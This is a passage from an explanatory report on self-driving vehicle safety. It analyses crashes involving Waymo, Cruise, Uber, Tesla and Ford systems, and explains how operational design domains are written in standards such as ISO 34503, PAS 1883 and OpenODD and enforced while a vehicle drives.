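Obeying the posted limit would not have prevented every crash that the researchers counted as speeding. In one of Mueller's examples, a Toyota Camry was going downhill round a bend in the rain, at close to the limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), when it slid on about 6 millimetres of standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. Investigators recorded the lack of tread on its rear tyres as the critical reason for the crash, but they also recorded that the driver was going too fast for the conditions. The car needed a limit that fell with the grip of its tyres, since a fixed cap of 64 km/h would have changed nothing.

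### The collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queued in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went around its front and hurried across the road behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it.

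The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The car braked and struck the girl near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 mph (10 km/h). The company's own model estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so both figures come only from Waymo. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters if the figures are right. William Riggs, a transport researcher at the University of San Francisco, similarly defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside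 Elementary School*, noting that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and that a faster collision would have been far more severe.

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, rejects the comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. Waymo's model compares how fast a person and the machine would react once the child becomes visible, but leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. Koopman argues that it is normal for children to appear between stopped vehicles outside a school in the morning, and that a careful and competent driver would have expected one. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might also have taken another route, and that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

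The braking formula shows how much each side's point matters. Assuming braking at 7 m/s², reacting only about 0.3 seconds sooner reduces the speed at which the car hits the girl from 14 mph to 6 mph. If the Waymo had been going about 16 mph instead of 17 when she appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped just short of her. This result hardly changes with the assumed delay and braking, because a car that has slowed to 6 mph needs only about half a metre more to stop. The slower-reacting human in Waymo's model would also have stopped in time if they had slowed to about 13 mph before the girl came into view.

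These calculations hold the distance fixed, although a slower car would also have arrived later and met her elsewhere on the road. Even so, they support Koopman's view. The machine's quick reaction made the impact milder, but a little caution beforehand would probably have prevented it.

If the 15 mph zone had continued past the crash site, a car that kept to the limit would probably have stopped in time. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, suggests that the Waymo was likely above 15 mph while still inside the zone. That is possible, but the NTSB's account doesn't establish it. With ordinary acceleration, a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before the girl appeared. If that is what happened, the car obeyed a sign that ended the lower limit while school traffic was still all around it.

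If a child could step out 2 metres ahead, the vehicle would have had to travel at about 10 km/h to satisfy the Vienna rule. Driving past a 100-metre queue at that speed would take about 35 seconds, compared with 13 seconds at 17 mph. An extra 22 seconds outside a school twice a day would hardly matter. If the same cap applied on every street with parked cars, however, a 5 km trip would take half an hour instead of 11 minutes, and the service would lose most of its customers, some of them to human drivers who go faster. Capping speed only in places and at times when children are about avoids much of this delay and loss of customers, but the operator needs to know where the schools are and when they open, and to notice when the street is busier than expected from the timetable.

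Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the issue much as Koopman does: whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the young pedestrians. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including how they follow posted speed limits. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached an answer. In September 2026 the NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

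### Slow vehicles in fast traffic

A vehicle slow enough to stop for anything ahead may still be hit from behind. One night in May 2024, a car rear-ended a Waymo on the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles. The Waymo was driving itself, with a test driver on board. According to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*, Waymo said the other car was going about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, and police reported mild to moderate injuries to both drivers.

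The account does not give the Waymo's speed, but two possible speeds show how a cap would affect a crash like this. If the car in front is doing 65 mph, the closing speed is 21 mph (34 km/h). If a cap holds it to 40 mph, the closing speed is 46 mph (74 km/h), and the cars have to absorb nearly five times as much energy. The driver behind also has less than half as long to notice, because a 100-metre gap closes in about 5 seconds instead of 11. A closing speed of 74 km/h is also far above the 30 km/h that Rizzi and colleagues would allow in a rear-end crash.

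The evidence on whether slow vehicles crash more often is less certain than the physics of a crash. David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways found that drivers well below the average speed were involved in more crashes, as were those well above it. Opponents of low limits have cited this U-shaped curve ever since. Later researchers found that much of the increase among slow drivers came from vehicles that had slowed to turn. A 1997 study of 60 km/h streets in Adelaide by Kloeden and colleagues found that crash risk rose steeply for cars above the average speed, with no clear increase for those below it.

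The objection to capping speed is strong on motorways but weak in towns, where a capped vehicle is perhaps 10 or 20 km/h slower than other traffic and the people most at risk are on foot. Early motorway systems largely avoided the problem because their caps limited them to traffic jams. An automated vehicle that cannot safely travel at the speed of free-flowing motorway traffic would do better to stay off the motorway, so the cap also limits which roads it can use.

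### Harm at very low speed

People can still get hurt even under a very low speed cap. In August 2021, one of Toyota's e-Palette shuttles, a self-driving bus with an operator on board, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a judo athlete with impaired sight, on a pedestrian crossing in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. The bus had stopped at the junction and was moving off again at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyota said that the sensors detected him and that both the automatic brake and the operator's braking were applied, but the bus touched him before it had stopped completely. Kitazono fell and missed his match because of his injuries.

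At 2 km/h, with a half-second delay, a vehicle stops in about 30 centimetres. But the formula assumes a stationary obstacle, and a person walking at an ordinary pace covers 70 centimetres during that delay. Below walking speed, the pedestrian's movement matters more than the vehicle's. A lower cap could hardly have helped Kitazono, but the bus would have protected him by staying where it was until the crossing was clear. His injury also supports the Swedish expert group's decision to set the tolerable impact speed for pedestrians at zero.

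Emergency braking can also injure passengers, even at low speed. In February 2020 an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop from about 7 mph (11 km/h), and a passenger slid from her seat to the floor and was hurt. NHTSA suspended passenger trips on the company's shuttles across ten states, and EasyMile later fitted seat belts. There was no collision, and the injury was caused by the braking that the sensing formula depends on. To prevent such injuries, a shuttle operator has to either belt every passenger or plan for braking gentle enough for people who are standing or unbelted, which lengthens the stopping distance and so requires a lower speed or a longer clear view.

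The most serious of these cases happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi was travelling at about 19 mph (31 km/h). It braked too late to make much difference, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

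Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then responded as its designers had intended for such a crash, by leaving the traffic lane to reach a minimal risk condition at the kerb. Nearly every measure in this area of road safety, from Tingvall and Haworth's 30 km/h to the injury curves, describes a single impact. Dragging instead injures a person through friction and crushing for as long as the vehicle keeps moving, even at very low speed.

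A lower speed cap might have made the first impact milder, though Cruise's car had little room to stop once the woman landed in front of it. A lower cap could not have made it safe for the car to pull over afterward. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November 2023 the company recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. The update makes the cars stay where they are after certain collisions but does not change how fast they drive.

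## How is an operational design domain written down?

Besides a speed cap, an operational design domain describes roads, weather, light and traffic. The manufacturer, the sensor suppliers, the testers and the authority that allows the vehicle on the road must all interpret the domain in the same way.

ASAM, an association that standardises the software tools carmakers use for development and testing, gives an example in the concept paper for its domain language, OpenODD. A city expects traffic at up to 60 km/h and at any density, with cyclists but no lorries, in sun, rain, fog or snow. A vehicle is designed for a top speed of 50 km/h, light or medium traffic, no cyclists, and sun or rain. The vehicle is not allowed to drive itself in that city because it is not designed for dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow. Its lower top speed is acceptable, provided it can cope with other cars travelling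 at 60 km/h. The two lists are quick to compare because they use the same headings with the same meanings.

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people at suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. All of them accepted SAE's definition of an operational design domain but said the industry had no standard format for writing one down. They also disagreed about where to begin. One interviewee described working out the domain from the system's intended uses, while another described starting with a domain and deriving the uses from it.

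Standards also define ordinary terms such as "heavy rain" differently. The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), suggests that heavy rain means 7.6 to 50 mm an hour, with "violent rain" and "cloudburst" above that. The lexicon of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an American industry group affiliated with SAE, has the same lower limit but, as ASAM reproduces it, no upper one. A vehicle whose domain includes heavy rain could therefore drive through a cloudburst under the American definition but not under the British one.

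### The three classes of condition in ISO 34503

The main international vocabulary is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which the International Organization for Standardization wrote mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its three top-level classes are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

Scenery is whatever stays in one place, including things that change state, such as traffic lights and drawbridges. The class also includes junctions, roadworks and *zones*, such as a geofenced area, a school zone or a street where tall buildings interfere with satellite signals. Its largest branch is the drivable area, which covers the type of road, its bends and slopes, the lanes and their markings, the signs, the edge and the surface.

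Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and connectivity. PAS 1883, on which much of the ISO taxonomy is based, gives numbers for many of these. Khastgir defines daylight as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux, and requires anyone who states a rainfall limit to give the period and area over which it is averaged. The period matters because an average of 6 mm an hour over one minute, which is moderate rain, could be 20 seconds of heavy rain at 18 mm an hour and 40 seconds of no rain.

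Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle itself. Khastgir lists the density and flow of traffic (which includes parked cars), the types of road user, the presence of ambulances or police cars, and the vehicle's own speed.

The taxonomy is a tree, and a statement that names a branch includes everything under it, so short statements tend to cover more than long ones. A statement that includes "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts, so a company whose vehicle can handle only light rain has to say so. ISO applies the same rule to zones, so everything inside a zone is part of the domain unless the statement excludes it. A company that drew a line around a city and wrote nothing more would be claiming every road and junction inside it.

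Conditions can also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. In another, the domain allows heavy rain for up to two minutes. The manufacturer has to define the limits objectively and in terms the vehicle can check while driving.

ISO also distinguishes the *target operational domain*, the conditions in which somebody expects the vehicle to work, from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around it at this moment. The city's list in ASAM's example is a target operational domain.

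### Unlisted conditions

A domain statement can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when some other condition holds. The writer also has to decide whether conditions the statement doesn't mention are included. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* that a *restrictive* definition includes only what it lists, while a *permissive* one includes everything except what it rules out.

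*Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the original domain of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The system was capped at 60 km/h and needed heavy traffic on a German motorway, at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. It handed control back to the driver in heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog and roadworks. The summary does not mention hail, so Drive Pilot had to stay off in hail on a restrictive reading but could keep driving on a permissive one.

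The difference grows when somebody extends the taxonomy. Suppose its entries for rain stop at "thunderstorm" and a later edition adds "cloudburst". ASAM explains that under a permissive definition, the new entry falls inside every existing domain that does not exclude it, even though the vehicle has not changed. Under a restrictive definition, it stays outside until the manufacturer adds it.

For this reason ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for the statement as a whole. It cites a British project's argument that engineers are unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for a feature they did not foresee, so such a feature cannot be in the domain as SAE defines it. *OpenODD* also lets the writer set the mode for individual attributes, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), so a company could be restrictive about weather and permissive about road signs.

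Restrictive definitions, however, take a lot of work to write. If the writer forgets to list bollards, the vehicle is outside its domain on any street that has them. Naming a larger branch of the tree, such as "street furniture", is easier, but it also brings in objects the engineers may never have considered.

### Who each document is for

In 2018 the American government published an early list of operating conditions, *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka. It sorted the conditions into six categories so that testers could build test cases from them. The AVSC followed in 2020 with a best practice that gave developers common terms and a framework for using them. PAS 1883, published a few months later, set out a minimum taxonomy for British trials.

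After ISO adopted much of the content of PAS 1883, a separate taxonomy was less necessary. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025) rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to the ISO standard, with more examples and more detail on the grammar of a statement. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the new version describes how wind and rain vary over time and distance, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

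| Document | Main use | Form | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2018 | Deriving tests | Prose and checklists | Treats the domain together with the system's responses and failures |
| AVSC best practice, 2020 | Common terms for developers | Framework and lexicon | Written by the industry |
| PAS 1883, 2020 and 2025 | British trials; now a guide to ISO 34503 | Taxonomy, then guidance | Detailed treatment of weather |
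| ISO 34503, 2023 | Shared international taxonomy | Structured statements that people can read | Rules for composing a statement |
| ASAM OpenODD 1.0, 2025 | Exchange between software tools | Data model with several file formats | Software can read and compare domains |
| GB/T 45312-2025 | Chinese national standard for declaring conditions | Hierarchy of permitted and forbidden elements | Includes the state of the driver and vehicle |

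OpenODD 1.0, which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, provides machine-readable formats for describing a domain, which the prose standards lack. A company can write its domain as a spreadsheet, in the data format YAML or in a language for test scenarios, and convert between these formats. A program can then check whether a given test lies inside the domain.

Sample statements in the standards show why software checks are worth having. Khastgir's model domain allows curved roads with a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m. Taken literally, this permits only bends with a radius under 2 millimetres, so a program would exclude every bend on the map. An engineer will guess that it means bends gentler than a 500-metre radius. The OpenODD concept paper defines "too cold" in two trial notations, with a threshold of 20°C in one and −20°C in the other.

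Skoglund and colleagues wrote an ISO-style domain in Pkl, an Apple configuration language that can reject values outside a set range. Their template accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, and users must choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic. It would reject 3.7 metres, the minimum lane width in Khastgir's sample, so somebody still has to choose sensible ranges.

China's standard covers more than the surroundings. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source project that has transcribed the standard, lists 144 elements in seven categories. Five describe the road, infrastructure, other road users, weather and digital information. The other two cover the people in the vehicle and the vehicle itself, which ISO leaves to an optional annex. The addition makes sense for a Level 3 car because the system cannot safely hand over to a sleeping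 driver, even on a dry, clear motorway. The Chinese format also has a place to specify how the system should respond when it meets a forbidden condition.

### A domain statement for an invented taxi service

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a district called Northgate. A short statement in the ISO style might read as follows.

- **Mode:** restrictive.
- **Zone:** include only places inside the Northgate boundary. The boundary does not by itself include anything within it.
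- **Drivable area:** include distributor roads and minor roads with clear lane markings and an asphalt surface, dry or wet. Exclude ice, snow and standing water.
- **Junctions and structures:** include crossroads, T-junctions, roundabouts, pedestrian crossings, buildings and street furniture.
- **Environment:** include daylight, and night with street lighting. Include rain up to 7.6 mm an hour, averaged over one minute at the vehicle.
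- **Traffic:** include motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
- **Vehicle speed:** include up to 50 km/h. If rain exceeds 2.5 mm an hour, include only up to 30 km/h.

The second sentence under "Zone" cancels ISO's rule that including a zone includes everything in it, because that rule fits poorly with the restrictive mode.

One evening, a taxi is following a cyclist along a lit minor road at 40 km/h, in rain of 4 mm an hour. Its surroundings are within the domain, but its speed is not. It can return to the domain by slowing to 30 km/h.

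If a taxi comes up behind a woman on a horse, it has left its domain in restrictive mode and needs its fallback, because horse riders are not on the list. In permissive mode, it is still inside its domain. It would be inside even in restrictive mode if the company had written "vulnerable road users" instead of "cyclists and pedestrians", because ISO's definition of that term includes horse riders. A writer looking for a shorter phrase could accidentally commit the company to handling horse riders.

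Finally, a man walks across a distributor road 80 metres from the nearest crossing. The statement includes pedestrians and does not limit where they walk, so he is inside the domain and the company has claimed that its taxi can deal with him. If the company had written "pedestrians at crossings", the taxi would still encounter him, but it might have a second or two to detect that he was outside its domain.

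### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Uber's test cars had such a gap. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, roughly 110 metres from the nearest crossing. The car that killed her was driving itself along an established test route with an operator on board. Brick paths on the central reservation looked like a place to cross, although signs beside them prohibited crossing there.

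According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for another second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

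With a half-second delay and hard braking, a car can stop from 44 mph in about 38 metres. Uber's test car was about 110 metres from the pedestrian when it detected her. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

The road, light and weather were all normal for the route, so a checklist of those conditions would not have revealed a problem. PAS 1883, a later taxonomy, might not have helped either. It lists pedestrian crossings under scenery and vulnerable road users under traffic, but no entry connects the two, so a company could include both and still have designed only for people on crossings. ASAM assigns the behaviour of road users to test scenarios rather than to the domain, so testers would have to think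 of someone crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

The French transport ministry defends this division in *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2022), which recommends leaving particular hazards, and the system's responses to them, out of the domain's definition. Otherwise, it argues, a car could be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and its driver would have to know which. On this view, a company that puts a car on city streets cannot use the definition to exclude pedestrians the car handles badly. If the car fails to cope with a pedestrian, it is defective. That seems right, since pedestrians have never seen the document and gain nothing from its exclusions.

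Even so, Uber would have benefited from writing its assumption down. A condition that pedestrians appear only at crossings would have been clearly unrealistic for Tempe, and any reviewer could have pointed out that the test route didn't meet it.

### Conditions missing from the lists

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik look for what such lists overlook. Their additions include local customs, the signals road users give to negotiate who goes first, and the age and detail of the map. They also want developers to specify which rare events are still in scope, such as a police officer stopping the vehicle. PAS 1883, published in 2020, has no entry for local customs or the age of the map, although users may add their own entries.

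ASAM acknowledges that a complete list is impossible. It asks only that a statement be complete relative to its taxonomy, so that every listed attribute is either included or excluded. Longer lists are also harder to test. If each of the 144 elements in the Chinese standard could simply be present or absent, there would be about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> combinations. Testers can try only a tiny share of them, and Khastgir warns that weather conditions, such as heavy rain and a strong breeze, can affect a vehicle differently in combination.

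Companies also have a commercial reason to stay vague. According to DGITM, a precise account of the hazards a system can handle reveals what its sensors can detect and recognise, which is probably the information manufacturers most want to keep secret.

### A taxonomy of the world, not of the vehicle

Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy". He thinks ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 are mistitled because they classify the operational domain, which includes features such as rain, motorways and cyclists. An operational design domain belongs to one particular system and changes whenever its engineers change a sensor.

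The standards blur the distinction between an operational design domain (ODD) and a target operational domain. ISO suggests that a city council could write an "ODD definition" when it buys a driverless service. But the council would not have designed the service, so it would be writing a target operational domain, which is a demand without evidence that any vehicle meets it.

A taxonomy supplies the headings, but engineers still have to work out what to write under them. Shakeri illustrates this with the 150-metre detection range that UN Regulation 157 requires at 130 km/h. Engineers have to find out how far their sensors reach in each kind of light and weather. In his example, a vehicle that relies on cameras alone cannot detect objects far enough away at night, so its domain must exclude driving at 130 km/h after dark. A reader could not tell from the completed form whether a company had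 measured its sensors' range or guessed it.

### Equal importance for unequal dangers

ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 both note that all attributes have equal importance. This is reasonable for a vocabulary, because the danger of a condition depends on the vehicle and the place, but it is a poor guide to safety, as the British samples show. Khastgir's model domain includes motorways and excludes cobblestones, but gives no maximum speed. It also excludes roads with barriers along the edge, which rules out the motorways that the Swedish expert group considers fit for high speeds.

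PAS 1883 also includes the domain statement for a real trial, in which the Capri project ran driverless pods among pedestrians in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The statement allows winds of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 mm an hour, and animals. It also gives no speed for the vehicle, although the specification includes speed among the attributes of a domain. The project presumably set a limit elsewhere, but readers can't tell from this statement how hard a pod might hit someone.

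In the invented taxi service, breaking one condition can be much more dangerous than breaking another. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead on a wet road that allows 4 m/s² of braking, and the taxi reacts in half a second. At its wet-weather limit of 30 km/h, the taxi hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller's curve gives a 6 percent risk of serious injury. If it has failed to detect the rain and is doing 50 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at about 47 km/h and the risk is 47 percent. Failing to detect a patch of faded lane marking breaks the same statement but may hurt nobody. ASAM's requirements for OpenODD call for optional qualifiers for probability and risk, which a company could use to record such figures beside each condition.

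## How does a vehicle recognise and respect the limits of its domain?

A manufacturer can state the limits of a domain in the owner's manual or write software that does not operate outside them. A limit in the manual works only if the driver knows about it and chooses to respect it.

### Autopilot outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. In May 2016 a Model S using it near Williston, Florida, drove at 74 mph (119 km/h) into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. The car passed underneath, and its driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The manual advised drivers to use it on limited-access roads, where no traffic crosses, but this highway had junctions and private driveways.

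The software restricted Autopilot based on seat belt use, speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead, but not the type of road. Tesla could have added that restriction with equipment already in the car, which could work out the road type from satellite positioning, commercial map data and speed signs. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards to limit each system to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to check that they had done so.

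After the crash, Tesla changed the software so that the type of road affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla contributed to the crash by not restricting the system to its intended conditions, and that NHTSA contributed by not developing a method of checking such restrictions.

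Restricting Autopilot by road type would not have prevented the other two Autopilot crashes that the board investigated from those years, because both happened on California freeways. In Mountain View in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle before an exit, where the car accelerated and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h). The lane markings were worn, so a domain that required clear markings would have excluded that location. However, the car had less than six seconds to detect the wear and hand over to a driver who was probably playing a game on his phone.

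A crash cushion in front of the barrier should have protected him, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not yet repaired it. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived with a working cushion. Like a roundabout, a cushion protects people whether or not the car is inside its domain.

Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had still not replied to the 2017 recommendation, while the NTSB considered the other carmakers' progress acceptable. Tesla told investigators that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. This fits the driver's legal role, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at supervising automation and often don't understand its limits. Under Vision Zero's third clause, the designer would be responsible for addressing such predictable misuse.

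The NTSB also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its intended domain posed an unreasonable risk, in a recommendation quoted in a reply by NHTSA (2020). The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) came with a list of recommendations on automated vehicles that still needed action. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The software update added alerts and extra checks for drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, but it did not block them. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update was enough, partly because drivers could reverse some of it.

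### Driver assistance confined to mapped roads

General Motors enforced its limit from the start. Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that it launched in 2017, uses a camera to track the driver's head position and works only on roads in GM's own detailed map. At launch the map contained only limited-access highways, so the system would not have engaged on the road near Williston. GM has since added some undivided roads. Ford's BlueCruise similarly allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved.

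The map stops drivers from using these systems on the wrong road by mistake, but a permitted road can still be dangerous because vehicles may be stopped on it. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night on freeways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Ford allows the system on both roads. According to NHTSA, Ford had designed it not to respond to distant stationary objects when travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid braking for false detections.

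### Four ways to avoid leaving the domain

A driverless vehicle cannot rely on someone inside to keep it within its limits. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes four strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its domain. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project on automated driving, summarises them. Most examples below use the invented Northgate taxi service.

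1. **Build the limit into the system.** Warg's example is a maximum speed of 60 km/h. If the software never requests more, the vehicle needs no separate check for this condition while driving.
2. **Check before accepting the trip.** The taxi company could refuse a journey if the destination is outside Northgate or the forecast includes snow. This offers no protection if the forecast is wrong.
3. **Define the limit in advance.** The company's map could mark where the street lighting ends, so that a taxi turns off before that point at night. This works only as long as the map is correct.
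4. **Measure the condition while driving.** The taxi needs a sensor to tell it that the rain has passed 7.6 mm an hour, and enough time to respond.

A company can often move a condition up this list by narrowing the service. For example, if Northgate's taxis ran only in months without snow, they would hardly need to detect it. But narrowing the service loses business, so companies that want to run all year have to rely more on sensors.

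### From the map to the fallback

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which considers automated trucks driving between depots, divides the response to an ODD exit into three parts. The vehicle must classify the current conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the permitted ones, and then carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. If each part succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the vehicle would still mishandle about 3 exits in 100.

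The vehicle first finds its position on a map and checks that its route stays inside the geofence. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, enough to confuse a motorway with the service road beside it. Most robotaxis therefore carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights, made beforehand by driving sensor-equipped cars along the streets. A vehicle can find its position to within centimetres by matching its lidar and camera data to this map. The map also covers places beyond the sensors' range, so the vehicle can prepare for a boundary 2 kilometres ahead.

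Maps go out of date as road crews repaint lanes, move signs and close streets. If the sensors clearly contradict the map, the vehicle can slow down and report the change to the rest of the fleet. A missing feature is harder to catch when the software also misjudges what the sensors detect. In May 2024 a driverless Waymo that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h). The map did not include the hard edge between the pole and the driving surface, and the software underestimated the damage that hitting the pole would cause. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles to correct both errors.

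A map cannot show whether it is raining, so the vehicle also measures weather and visibility. Cameras, lidar and rain sensors detect some of these conditions directly, and a weather service can warn of others. But even if the vehicle measures a change correctly, the change may already have made its position unsafe. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, uses the distance to the car ahead as an example. Suppose an automated car follows another at 100 km/h, and both can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road. If the automated car takes half a second to start braking, it needs a gap of about 14 metres. If rain then reduces its braking to 4 m/s² and the other car's to 5 m/s², it needs about 33 metres. If it drops back by driving 5 km/h slower, it will be too close for about 14 seconds.

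In Fraunhofer's proposed test, the car checks whether it could still brake hard enough to avoid a collision if the car ahead made an emergency stop, and how long it would need to restore a safe gap. If both results are acceptable, it continues. Otherwise it begins a transition to a minimal risk condition.

Comparing a measurement with the written limit also takes time. In the Northgate statement, the limit applies to rainfall averaged over one minute. If rain suddenly starts falling at 30 mm an hour, the average takes about 15 seconds to pass 7.6 mm an hour, and a taxi at 50 km/h travels about 210 metres in that time. A shorter averaging period would give a faster response but would also make the system react to every brief burst of rain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a related problem with sharp limits. If a vehicle's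 domain ends at 90 percent humidity and the humidity is near that level, the vehicle can cross the boundary many times without detecting it. Engineers commonly handle repeated crossings by setting a stricter limit for returning than for leaving. Northgate's taxis, for example, might resume service only after the rain had stayed below 6 mm an hour for ten minutes.

The last step is the fallback, and if this is a handover to a person, it can go wrong even when the vehicle detects the exit from its domain in good time. Warg describes three hazards: the person's belief about who is driving does not match the system's state, the person or the system has to take control while unprepared, or the handover takes so long that it affects the driving. In the project's truck example, the system negotiates with the driver and stops the truck in its lane if the driver does not take over.

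### Shrinking the domain when something fails

A fault can change what a vehicle is able to handle even when the road and weather stay the same. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018), a University of Waterloo thesis, proposes shrinking the domain to match what the vehicle can still do. Many faults don't require the vehicle to stop, so the aim is to keep as much of its function as possible.

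*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 version of the design by Colwell and others. Health monitors report the state of the vehicle's sensors and functions. One program uses these reports to work out the *restricted operational domain*, and another checks whether the vehicle is inside it. A supervisor then selects a mode of operation, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

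Suppose a long-range sensor fails, and the distance at which the vehicle can reliably detect an obstacle falls from 100 metres to 25. On a dry road, with a half-second delay before braking, its highest safe speed drops from 123 km/h to 56. A vehicle on a 50 km/h street can carry on. One travelling at 100 km/h is now outside its restricted domain, and if it slows gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about 6 seconds and 130 metres to get back inside. Over that distance, it could not stop in time for an obstacle first detected 25 metres ahead. Braking harder would shorten this period but might cause a rear-end collision.

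Nolte and colleagues point out that the 2018 design deferred the question of how the driving software should use the monitors' results. They want a vehicle to plan within its remaining abilities, for example by avoiding a lane change that depends on a faulty sensor. Such planning can take seconds, so they think the vehicle may also need a separate, faster fallback for critical errors.

### Reading the domain from camera images

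To recognise and respect the limits of its domain, a vehicle must first detect the conditions around it. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which accept images and answer in words, could do this from photographs. The models were general-purpose and had not been trained for the task, so an engineer could in principle add a new condition by describing it instead of collecting thousands of examples.

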